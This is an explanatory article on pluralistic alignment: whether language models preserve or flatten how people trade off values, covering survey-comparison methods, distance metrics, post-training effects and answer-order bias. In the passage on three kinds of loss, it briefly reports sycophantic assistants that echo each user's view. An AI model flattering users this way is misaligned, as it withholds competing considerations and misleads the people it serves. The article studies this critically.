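# Measuring Whether a Language Model Preserves or Averages Out Value Trade-offs

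## What it means to preserve or average out a value trade-off

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies turn such programs into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people ask these assistants questions that have no agreed answer. On many of these questions, people who know the same facts still disagree because they care about different things to different degrees. Researchers in a field called pluralistic alignment study what an assistant should do with such disagreement and how to measure what it does.

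A *value trade-off* is how much of one value, say privacy, a person or a model gives up for another, say safety, when they can't have both. *Value flattening* is the loss of real differences in how people weigh values. A model can flatten these differences by giving only the majority view, only a midpoint, or only a single view for each group.

Suppose 100 people are asked whether they favour letting the police use face recognition in public places. Of these, 35 strongly favour it, 20 favour it, 5 choose "neither", 10 oppose it and 30 strongly oppose it. If we code these answers from +2 for "strongly favour" to −2 for "strongly oppose", the mean is (35 × 2 + 20 × 1 + 5 × 0 − 10 × 1 − 30 × 2) / 100 = 0.20. The nearest option on the scale is "neither", which only 5 people chose, while 65 chose one of the two ends.

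### Trade-offs between people and within one person

A survey answer shows a person's conclusion but very little of the weighing behind it. Someone who strongly favours face recognition may care little about privacy, or may care about it a great deal but believe the cameras hardly threaten it. The *answer distribution*, meaning the share of answers that falls on each option, is therefore indirect evidence about trade-offs. To observe a trade-off directly, a researcher has to vary how much of one value people must give up to get more of the other, and watch what they do.

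Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) did this with an imaginary war in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. One country is certain to win. It can bomb civilians, which ends the war sooner, fight conventionally, which kills more soldiers, or do some of each. In one version, every four civilians sacrificed save about six soldiers. The researchers gave 1,745 people 21 versions, with the number of soldiers saved per civilian ranging from 1.17 to 7. Each person went through the set twice. In one round, neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war. In the other, either the civilians had supported it or the soldiers had volunteered.

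In at least one condition, 71% of people chose an intermediate solution. They also moved towards saving soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. To test whether the answers were consistent, Guzmán and colleagues counted contradictions, cases in which a person's choices implied both that one outcome was more right than another and that it was not. When both sides were unwilling, 71% of participants produced no contradictions, while random answering produces a median of 61. So for many people, a conflict of values ends in a compromise that responds to the stakes rather than in a random choice or a fixed rule.

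Participants differed widely. Most compromised, but 367 gave the same extreme answer every time in both conditions. Guzmán and colleagues also estimated the average weight on civilian lives, on a scale where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally. It was 0.61 when neither side had wanted the war, 0.49 when the civilians had supported it and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. This evidence suggests that how a person trades off values depends on the situation. The three weights describe a "representative agent" rather than any particular participant. The agent's answer to each version is the average of everyone's answers, so it is a compromise even though 29% of participants never compromised.

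### Values with no rate of exchange

Weighting values assumes that a loss of privacy and a gain in safety can be measured on a common scale. Many philosophers deny this for at least some values. Isaiah Berlin, the political philosopher most associated with this view, held that liberty, equality, mercy and other fundamental values have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) uses Berlin's view to argue against attempts to build human values into AI systems, on the grounds that if the values have no common measure, there are no correct weights for a designer to find.

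In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* (revised in 2025), Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual argument for such cases uses Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the original two were not equal.

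The same test works on the police cameras. A resident who cannot rank a city with face recognition above or below a city without it may still be unable to rank them after the police promise to delete the images a day sooner. On the questionnaire, this resident will probably tick "neither", and so will someone who is truly indifferent. Coding both answers as 0 places both people exactly halfway between the two camps, even though the resident who cannot rank the cities does not hold that middle position.

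Some philosophers who resist the argument hold that the options do compare and that people just don't know how. John Broome and others treat "better than" as vague, like "bald", so there may be no fact about whether one option is better or the two are equal. Ruth Chang accepts the example and adds a fourth relation, "on a par", to better, worse and equal. Wlodek Rabinowicz takes this to mean that it is rationally permissible to prefer either option. If this is true of face recognition, the 35 people at one end and the 30 at the other may all be reasoning without error, in which case an answer halfway between theirs would not correct anyone's mistake.

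The classic case of a hard choice is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the idea to software. A system that adds up weighted objectives and picks the highest total always ranks one option first or finds an exact tie, so it cannot identify the options as incommensurable. Wang treats incommensurability as a relation between options, not between values as such. A trivial loss of privacy for a great gain in safety may be an easy choice even if another trade-off between the same two values is hard.

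The war experiment is evidence against the most sweeping form of the objection, because participants contradicted themselves far less often than they would have if they had picked arbitrarily among outcomes they could not rank. But participants had to choose the most right solution every time, which left little room for "I cannot say". The results also fit a weaker claim rather well. David Wiggins, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier *Incommensurable Values* (2007), calls two values incommensurable if "there is no general way in which A and B trade off" across all the situations where they meet. If so, we would expect the average weight to change with the circumstances, roughly as it did when it moved from 0.49 to 0.80. However, a defender of a general trade-off rate can answer that the formula should include willingness to fight.

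Where values have no rate of exchange, no test can score a model on reproducing one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) concede in *Position*, a proposal that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, that tests that steer a model from one trade-off to another are incompatible with the view that values cannot be traded off. People still choose between such values, however, and a model can reproduce the spread of their choices or set out the conflict in its reply, whether or not a rate exists.

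### How a model comes to have an answer distribution

Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A *post-trained model* is the same model after further training to be a helpful assistant, commonly on people's judgments of which of two replies is better.

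To write a reply, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because of this *sampling*, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A model therefore has an answer distribution, much as a population does. Researchers can estimate this distribution by asking the question many times and counting the answers, or read it from the *first-token probabilities*, the probabilities the model gives to each option's letter or number as the first token of its reply.

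Suppose the five answers on face recognition are labelled A to E, and a model gives these letters probabilities of 0.28, 0.16, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.24. The remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens, perhaps the opening word of a longer reply. Dividing each of the five probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives 35%, 20%, 5%, 10% and 30%, which exactly match the human shares. But this calculation ignores the 20% chance that the model would start its reply with something other than one of the five letters. Many systems can also be set to choose the most likely token every time instead of sampling at random, and this model would then answer A, "strongly favour", on every run.

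Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a base model might preserve a spread of opinion because its training rewards it for predicting each continuation about as often as that continuation occurs. If internet users answer a question in several ways, the model does best by giving each answer a probability that matches its frequency. Post-training does not reward this matching. They offered this as a hypothesis, with some early measurements, and it concerns people who write on the internet rather than the general public. Researchers can also change the distribution with a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a member of a named group or as a described person.

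### Five imagined models and three kinds of loss

Five invented models represent the same 100 people in different ways. The midpoint model always answers "neither". The majority model always answers "strongly favour", which is the most common answer but not a majority, since only 35 people hold it, though 55 are in favour to some degree. The random model puts 20% on each option. The caricature model treats the public as two groups of 50, one always strongly in favour and the other always strongly against. The matching model reproduces the human shares.

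| | Strongly favour | Favour | Neither | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people | 35% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 0.20 |
| Midpoint | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Caricature | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Matching | 35% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 0.20 |

The midpoint, random and caricature models have the same mean, so comparing averages would make them look equally close to the public. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions for reasons like this. Even then, the word "flattening" refers to losses in three places.

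*Across a population*, the range of answers shrinks or shifts. The midpoint model loses the views of 95 of the 100 people this way, and the majority model loses those of 65. The random model is harder to classify, because its answers are spread as widely as possible but the spread is unrelated to what people think.

A model can preserve the disagreement between groups but erase the disagreement *within a group*, as the caricature model does. Only 35 people in the example strongly favour face recognition, so at least 15 of the 50 in the model's favourable group must hold some other view. A model can also get the overall totals right while getting each group wrong. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) construct a case with two equal groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still gets the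 overall 50% right.

A single answer can leave out the competing considerations. About 35 of every 100 people who consult the matching model read "strongly favour" and learn nothing about the case against. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) makes this criticism of assistants that tend to agree with the user. A model that echoed each user would reproduce the distribution of its users' expressed views across all its conversations, but it would never show any user a view other than their own.

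### Three definitions of pluralism, and where they collide

Sorensen and colleagues give three definitions of what it would be for a model to do better.

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents all reasonable answers in its response. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
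- *Steerable pluralism*: when a user or developer requests a particular perspective, such as a value, a school of thought or a group, the model's response reflects it faithfully.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model is as likely to give each answer as the *reference population*, the people whose answers serve as the comparison.

Each definition has a weakness that its proposers admit. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance. Steering a model towards a broadly defined group can produce stereotypes. Matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose assistant should match.

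These definitions can also conflict, as Sorensen and colleagues note of the Overton and distributional kinds. The matching model satisfies the distributional definition perfectly, but every reply fails the Overton definition because it contains only one view. A model that always sets out the cases for and against and stops there meets the Overton definition but has no meaningful answer distribution. If a researcher assigns its replies to the five options anyway, most will presumably be classed as "neither", making the model indistinguishable from the midpoint model. The caricature model responds visibly to persona prompts, so it will pass a steerability test that checks only whether answers change. The matching model, if it ignored persona prompts, would still satisfy the distributional definition perfectly but would not be steerable.

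Wu and Bodhwani observe that a single system may pursue more than one of these aims. A product could set out several views for a user who wants advice and match population shares for a researcher who wants a simulated survey. The aims conflict within a single reply to a single prompt. Research has so far given much less attention to Overton pluralism than to the other two aims. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the eligible papers in their survey by aim and reference population and got 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton.

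### Why training on pooled preferences tends to average

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, raters compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to give each reply a single score that predicts their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that score well. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an early theoretical account of how this process handles disagreement between raters. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never sees, such as who the rater is. It proves that, with unlimited data and no limits on the form of the scores, the reward model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that a reply wins against the other replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern,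 Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Borda ranking favours widely acceptable replies over divisive ones, even when the divisive ones have passionate support. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as a model fitted to a "mythical" user, and shows that in bad cases it leaves real users much less satisfied on average than they could have been. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that assistants may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the arithmetic of their training, and not only because of deliberate caution.

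Suppose the 100 people compare the five answers in pairs, and each person prefers the answer closer to their own, with ties split evenly. "Favour" then wins 59% of its comparisons, "neither" 56%, "oppose" 49%, "strongly favour" 48% and "strongly oppose" 37%. "Neither", which 5 people hold, outranks "strongly favour", which 35 people hold. Post-training then moves probability towards the high-scoring answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that when developers constrain it only weakly, even a small gap in score can shift a lot of probability.

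"Averaging" is a loose word for this, because the same procedure can produce a compromise in one case and majority rule in another. With only two replies to choose from, the Borda count just counts how many people prefer each one and ignores how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which benefits the majority slightly but does serious harm to the low-income minority.

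The outcome also depends on how the preference data are collected and processed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training follows the pairwise majority when a single person labels each comparison. Halpern and colleagues add that if developers replace split votes with the majority's choice, the resulting rule scores each reply by the number of majority contests it wins. On face recognition, neither method would change the winner, since "favour" beats every other answer head to head, 65 to 35 against "strongly favour" and 55 to 45 against "neither".

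All of this theory assumes an idealised reward model that can score every reply independently. Real reward models must generalise from sparse data, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model can rank a reply below one that every rater liked less. Comparing assistants' answers with opinion surveys is the most direct way to find out whether post-training narrows those answers in practice.

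## Comparing a model's answers with opinion surveys

To compare a model with the public, a researcher picks questions that pollsters have already asked a reference population and collects the model's answer distribution on each one. The researcher then computes the distance between the model's distribution and the population's, and averages it across questions. Each step involves a choice that can change the result.

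Later work followed the approach that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran on its national panel. For each question, they calculated how answers were distributed among all respondents and within each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. They then showed the question to a model with the options lettered in Pew's order, took the probability the model gave each letter as the first token of its answer, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. They compared refusals separately because "refused" does not fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

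Other researchers sample many replies and count them, or ask the model to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable, because they measure different things. A model may also favour an option because of its letter or position in the list, so Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options reordered.

### Three ways to measure distance

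*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of people and of model answers that fall on option i. For the midpoint model in the face-recognition example, the differences are 0.35, 0.20, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.30. They add up to 1.90, and the distance is half of that, 0.95. So 95% of the model's answers would have to change to match the public's distribution.

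*Wasserstein distance* also accounts for how far the answers must move. To match the midpoint model, the 65 people at the two ends must each move two steps and the 30 moderates one step, an average of (65 × 2 + 30 × 1) / 100 = 1.60 steps per person. To match the majority model, 20 people must move one step, 5 two, 10 three and 30 four, an average of 1.80.

*Jensen–Shannon distance* compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

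JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i)/M(i))

This formula gives the Jensen–Shannon *divergence*, and the distance is its square root. With base-2 logarithms, both range from 0 to 1, but their values can differ considerably. For example, the random model has a divergence of 0.07 from the public and a distance of 0.26. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which one they report.

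| Model | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | Wasserstein (scale steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.60 |
| Majority | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.80 |
| Caricature | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Matching | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The midpoint model is the worst of the five on total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance, but it beats the majority model on Wasserstein distance. Whether averaging scores worse than giving only the most common answer therefore depends on the metric. Santurkar and colleagues had a good reason to choose Wasserstein distance. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is surely closer than one that always answers "not at all", yet both have a total variation distance of 1. The drawback is that "neither" is never more than two steps from any answer, so a model can do fairly well by taking a position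 that hardly anyone holds.

Reporting more than one metric helps. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Jensen–Shannon distance as their main measure because it also works for options with no natural order. They then repeated the comparison with Wasserstein distance, which is meaningful only for ordered scales, and reached the same conclusions.

The random model has the second-best score on all three metrics, although its answers contain no information about people. When a question divides the public, an even spread of answers is never very far from the survey result. The distance between a model's answers and the survey's is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distance for random guessing.

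Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build this comparison into their score:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, uniform))

"Uniform" means an equal share on every option. On face recognition, the matching model scores 100, the random model 0, the caricature model −40, the majority model −160 and the midpoint model −280. Hu and colleagues divide by the average uniform distance over a whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero on any question where people split exactly evenly.

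Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, used a more demanding baseline. They took unpublished data from a 2010 experiment in which Koreans chose instant noodles under 12 promotions, and asked ten models to answer as the shoppers had. The baseline ignored the promotions and always predicted the shoppers' pooled answers. On the number of packs bought, several models came fairly close to the human averages, but none beat the baseline's Wasserstein distance of 0.641, and the best model scored 1.467. Several models did beat the baseline on the choice of brand.

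A small distance can also hide the complete loss of a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model misses an answer that one person in ten gives. Researchers who want to detect flattening need to check for missing answers as well as compute a distance.

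### How much distance chance produces

Suppose a researcher estimates the matching model's answer distribution from 100 replies, without knowing that it matches the public's exactly. The counts might be 38, 17, 6, 9 and 30, a total variation distance of 0.04 from the public's distribution. Over many repetitions, the distance averages about 0.07. With 1,000 replies, the average falls to about 0.02.

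Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this *noise floor*. Distances can't be negative, so chance errors never cancel out, and a perfect model sampled 100 times per question would still have an average distance of about 0.07 on questions like this one. Reading the model's probabilities directly avoids sampling error in its answers, but the human figures come from samples too. If the 100 people are a random sample from a town, and the researcher compares them with 100 replies from a model that matches the whole town, the expected distance is about 0.10.

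Most reported distances are far above this floor. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models' answers with human answers on party preference, immigration, religion and a Chinese business scandal. When the models were given no description of the person answering, the total variation distances ranged from 0.13 to 0.83, and larger models were not consistently closer to the human answers. Wang and colleagues also gave the models profiles of individual people and averaged the answers. The average stabilized after about 50 to 100 simulated people, but adding more did not correct the models' systematic errors.

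### The early comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues turned Wasserstein distance into an alignment score by dividing it by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. On face recognition, the midpoint model scores 0.60, the majority model 0.55 and the random model 0.90.

They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall US public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were further from the public than its base models, and their answers moved towards those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people.

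The most direct evidence of flattening came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. On most questions, it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden, then president, more than 99% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers on contentious topics with exaggerated versions of each political group's views, in which most of the probability sat on the group's most common answer. The model's answers matched the exaggerated views of liberals and moderates better than their actual views.

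The base models' good scores are harder to interpret. Santurkar and colleagues reported scores for five ideological groups and five income groups, and ada, the smallest of OpenAI's base models, had the highest score of the nine models for all ten, including both the very conservative (0.811) and the very liberal (0.791). A model whose answers were merely spread across the answer options would produce the same pattern. The feedback-trained models clearly gave narrower answers, but these scores don't show that the base models had learned what Americans think.

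Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. They built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They measured the similarity between one post-trained Anthropic model's answers and each country's as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers most similar to Russia's.

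One question asks people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model gave almost no probability to one side of a trade-off that divides people within countries as well as between them.

Neither study was designed to measure the effect of post-training on a wide range of models. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions more directly, testing each with five prompts. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and the US public's rose from the base to the post-trained version, from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B. For GPT-3 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3's post-trained version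 gave answers closer to people's than its base version did, though Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that OpenAI had built the post-trained version from that base version.

For comparison, they put the distance between the American and Japanese publics at 0.26. The base models were already further than that from the American public, and post-training increased the distance.

### Where people agree and where they divide

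SimBench, a broader and more recent test, combines 20 datasets covering moral dilemmas, economic choices, opinion surveys and personality tests. Hu and colleagues ran 45 models on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored highest, with 40.8 out of 100. Ten models scored below 0, which means their answers were further from the human answers than an equal split across all options would have been. The models did best on ordinary opinion questions and worse on moral dilemmas and risky choices. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference.

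To see when post-training helps, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the human answers are, scaled from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (people split evenly over all the options). On questions where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and turned into a loss at an entropy of about 0.8. The face-recognition question has an entropy of 0.89, which is in the range where post-training tends to hurt.

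Hu and colleagues attribute this to what each stage of training rewards, much as Sorensen and colleagues did. Their statistical analysis splits the effect of post-training into a gain of 6.46 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points from narrower answers.

Part of the pattern may have another explanation. The best base model scored only 15.9, not far above the 0 that a uniform guess would get. A model that spreads its answers without knowing much about people will seem accurate where people are divided and inaccurate where they agree, so post-training will appear to hurt in the first case and help in the second. Hu and colleagues also used first-token probabilities for the base models and stated percentages for the post-trained ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the measurement method.

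### Moral dilemmas from an advice forum

Most opinion surveys don't record why people answer as they do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and other users reply with a verdict and a reason.

Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 Reddit posts from the second half of 2024. Language models are trained on Reddit and might have memorised some cases, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral story. They then asked the same model three times whether the story came from the forum and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from there. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments of whether the behaviour was acceptable, an average of 32 per dilemma.

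They asked ten models for a verdict and a reason, repeating each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. They then measured the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model replies that found the behaviour acceptable. With only two options, this equals the total variation distance. OpenAI's models had an average gap of about 0.25. A panel that combined the verdicts of several models had the smallest gap, at 0.22. Prompts that gave the model an age and gender drawn from the forum's users did not improve on the best single models.

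An average gap of 0.25 is hard to judge on its own. The dilemmas fall in nearly equal numbers into five bands, from those where people split almost evenly to those where over 90% agree. If the splits are spread evenly within each band, a model that called the behaviour acceptable exactly half the time would have an average gap of about 0.25, and so would a model that always gave the majority's verdict. The first would be off by 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas and 0.45 on the clearest ones, and the second would show the reverse pattern.

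The real models behaved much more like the majority model. Their answers were close to people's where over 90% of people agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the gap rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for OpenAI's models. On many divided dilemmas, the models gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable", as they would in a clear case.

Russo and colleagues then used a classifier, a program that labels text, to extract the values mentioned in each explanation. They grouped the resulting 3,783 different expressions into 60 values, such as autonomy, honesty and care. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models' top ten accounted for 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for the people's top ten. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Entropy, again on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged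 0.57 for people's explanations and 0.46 for the models', and the difference was largest where people disagreed most.

These figures depend on how the 3,783 expressions were grouped. The automatic groups barely separated, scoring 0.09 where 1 would be perfect, and five people corrected them by hand. But Russo and colleagues applied the same 60 values to both sides, and the grouping alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 81.6% against 35.2%. The gap suggests that the models reduce the variety of reasons as well as verdicts. A model could match the share of people who give each verdict and still justify almost all of its answers by autonomy and care.

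Their remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works through the prompt:

1. Count how often people mention each of the 60 values across all the dilemmas.
2. Adjust these frequencies for the topic of the dilemma.
3. Draw a small set of values at random from the adjusted frequencies, for instance three values with a weight for each.
4. Tell the model to judge the dilemma by those values, and repeat with a new draw for every reply.

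The average gap fell from the panel's 22 percentage points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions dropped from 81.6% to 51.3%, and entropy rose to 0.52. Profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment, did not improve the results, so the detail of the 60 values seems to matter.

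The prompt specifies which values the model should use, which partly explains their wider range. It doesn't specify the verdicts, so they are better evidence. On the most divided dilemmas, tossing a coin would also come within about 5 points, but neither coin tosses nor a majority model could reduce the overall gap to 8 points. With 32 judgments on each side, sampling error alone should leave even a perfect model about 8 points off. A gap of 8 is therefore surprisingly good for a method that uses only a dilemma's topic and how often people mention each value. However, Russo and colleagues took those frequencies from the whole dataset, including the dilemmas they tested. Testing the method on new dilemmas, or on people outside this one forum, would show how much of the improvement remains.

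### Training a model to match people's answers

Developers can also train a model directly on survey results. Sorensen and colleagues suggested this in *Position* but doubted how well it would carry over to new questions. Jo (2026) tested this kind of training in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using a small post-trained model, Llama 3.2 1B. The training penalised the model according to how poorly its probabilities predicted the share of people who chose each answer, rather than rewarding one correct option. This penalty is smallest when the two distributions are identical.

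On OpinionQA questions the model had not seen in training, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the dataset. Jo also tried temperature scaling, a much simpler fix that uses a single number to make all of a model's answers more or less spread out without changing which option is most likely. That alone reduced the distance to 0.17, so perhaps half of the improvement came from correcting the overall spread, and the rest from learning something about how people answer particular questions.

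Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Nearly every combination brought some improvement. The largest gains came between related topics. Training on politics or Covid-19 helped with questions about trust in institutions, and training on technology helped with questions about its place in everyday life. Correcting the overall spread would help on every topic, which may explain why the gains were widespread, but it doesn't explain why they were largest between related topics.

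Training also had side effects. After training on OpinionQA, the model scored lower on most of the subjects Jo examined in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a separate experiment, Jo trained the model to match short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess what 100 people said. The model's general knowledge improved, but it cut off about a third of its stories and told jokes without their punchlines.

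The results also vary by model. Wu and colleagues took a published method for training on survey distributions and tested it on GlobalOpinionQA, using separate questions for training and testing. For Mistral 7B, the Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.217 after training, compared with 0.327 when they only asked the model to answer for a given country. For Qwen2.5 7B, training gave a worse result, 0.539 compared with 0.394. Two other models improved.

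Wu and colleagues' own method needs no survey answers. It uses public statistics to list a country's demographic groups, has a model write several viewpoints for each group, and averages the predictions. This gave distances of 0.27 to 0.29 on all four models. In theory, each group should be weighted by its size, but weighting all groups equally gave slightly better results, apparently because the predictions were less accurate for the larger groups. A method can therefore match the public's overall answers more closely by giving groups the wrong weights.

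### Whose opinions, and whether to match them

A distance is always measured from a particular reference population. A neighbouring town might lean the other way on face recognition, with 30% strongly in favour, 10% in favour, 5% neither, 20% opposed and 35% strongly opposed. The model that matched the first town perfectly would be at a total variation distance of 0.15 from this one. No single answer distribution can match both towns. Santurkar and colleagues make the same point about Democrats and Republicans on guns, and conclude that a model cannot represent every group by default.

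Researchers often use whatever population has already answered the questions. OpinionQA covers people in the United States, and the Moral Dilemma Dataset covers Reddit users who choose to judge strangers' conduct. Durmus and colleagues compare the model with whole countries, and acknowledge that this does not settle how to handle disagreement within each country. Comparing the model with smaller groups would show more of that disagreement, but each group has fewer respondents, which increases sampling noise.

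Even with the right population, a close match may be undesirable. Some of SimBench's questions are factual, and a perfect score on them requires a model to give wrong answers as often as people do. Other questions measure belief in conspiracy theories, and on these even the best models often matched people's answers less closely than a uniform guess would. A social scientist simulating a survey would call that a failure, but someone asking an assistant whether a conspiracy theory is true would not want it to endorse the theory as often as the public does.

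Santurkar and colleagues describe their dataset as a probe rather than a benchmark to optimise. Durmus and colleagues likewise decline to say how closely a model ought to represent any country. Wu and Bodhwani draw the underlying distinction between finding out what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it. Someone forecasting a referendum needs the real distribution of opinion even if the majority is mistaken, while an adviser may have good reason to depart from it.

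It is hard to decide when the majority is wrong. Evidence can correct a mistaken belief about how often face recognition misidentifies someone, but it can't settle how much privacy a given gain in safety is worth. A developer who overrides the public on that question is replacing the public's weighting of the two with another. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the developer first rules out unreasonable answers and then matches the population on the rest. If a developer excluded "strongly oppose" and rescaled the other answers, the total variation distance between the model's answers and the public's would be 0.30, the share of people whose view the developer had removed.

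## Whether a model's survey answers measure opinions at all

Comparing a model's survey answers with the public's assumes that the model picks options for their content. If it mostly picks whichever option is labeled A or comes last in the list, its answer distribution reflects the layout of the questionnaire, and its distance from the public's answers is not evidence about values.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) made the most thorough case for this objection in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey. The questions cover basic facts such as sex, education, health insurance and income, and the census data contain answers from about 3.2 million people. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they read the models' answers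 from first-token probabilities.

In the census, answers to the question about sex split almost evenly, while most people answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. The base models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions. The spread depended much more on the model's size than on the question.

### A-bias and the order of the answers

To find out why, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that each answer took its turn next to the letter A. They then measured *A-bias*:

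A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

P(A) is the probability that the model picks A, averaged over the different orders, and k is the number of options. A model that ignores the letters picks A with probability 1/k, so its A-bias is 0. All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and post-training did little to reduce it. The bias persisted when the researchers moved the letter A to other places in the list, so it isn't only a preference for the first option.

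A hypothetical "letter model" picks A 60% of the time and each of the other four letters 10% of the time, regardless of the answers' content. On the face-recognition question, it would pick "strongly favour" 60% of the time with the answers in their usual order, and "strongly oppose" just as often with the order reversed.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the probability of each answer over all the orders, and they call the result the *adjusted* response. In the example, each answer is labeled A in one fifth of the orders, so the letter model's adjusted share for each answer is 1/5 × 60% + 4/5 × 10% = 20%, the same as the random model's.

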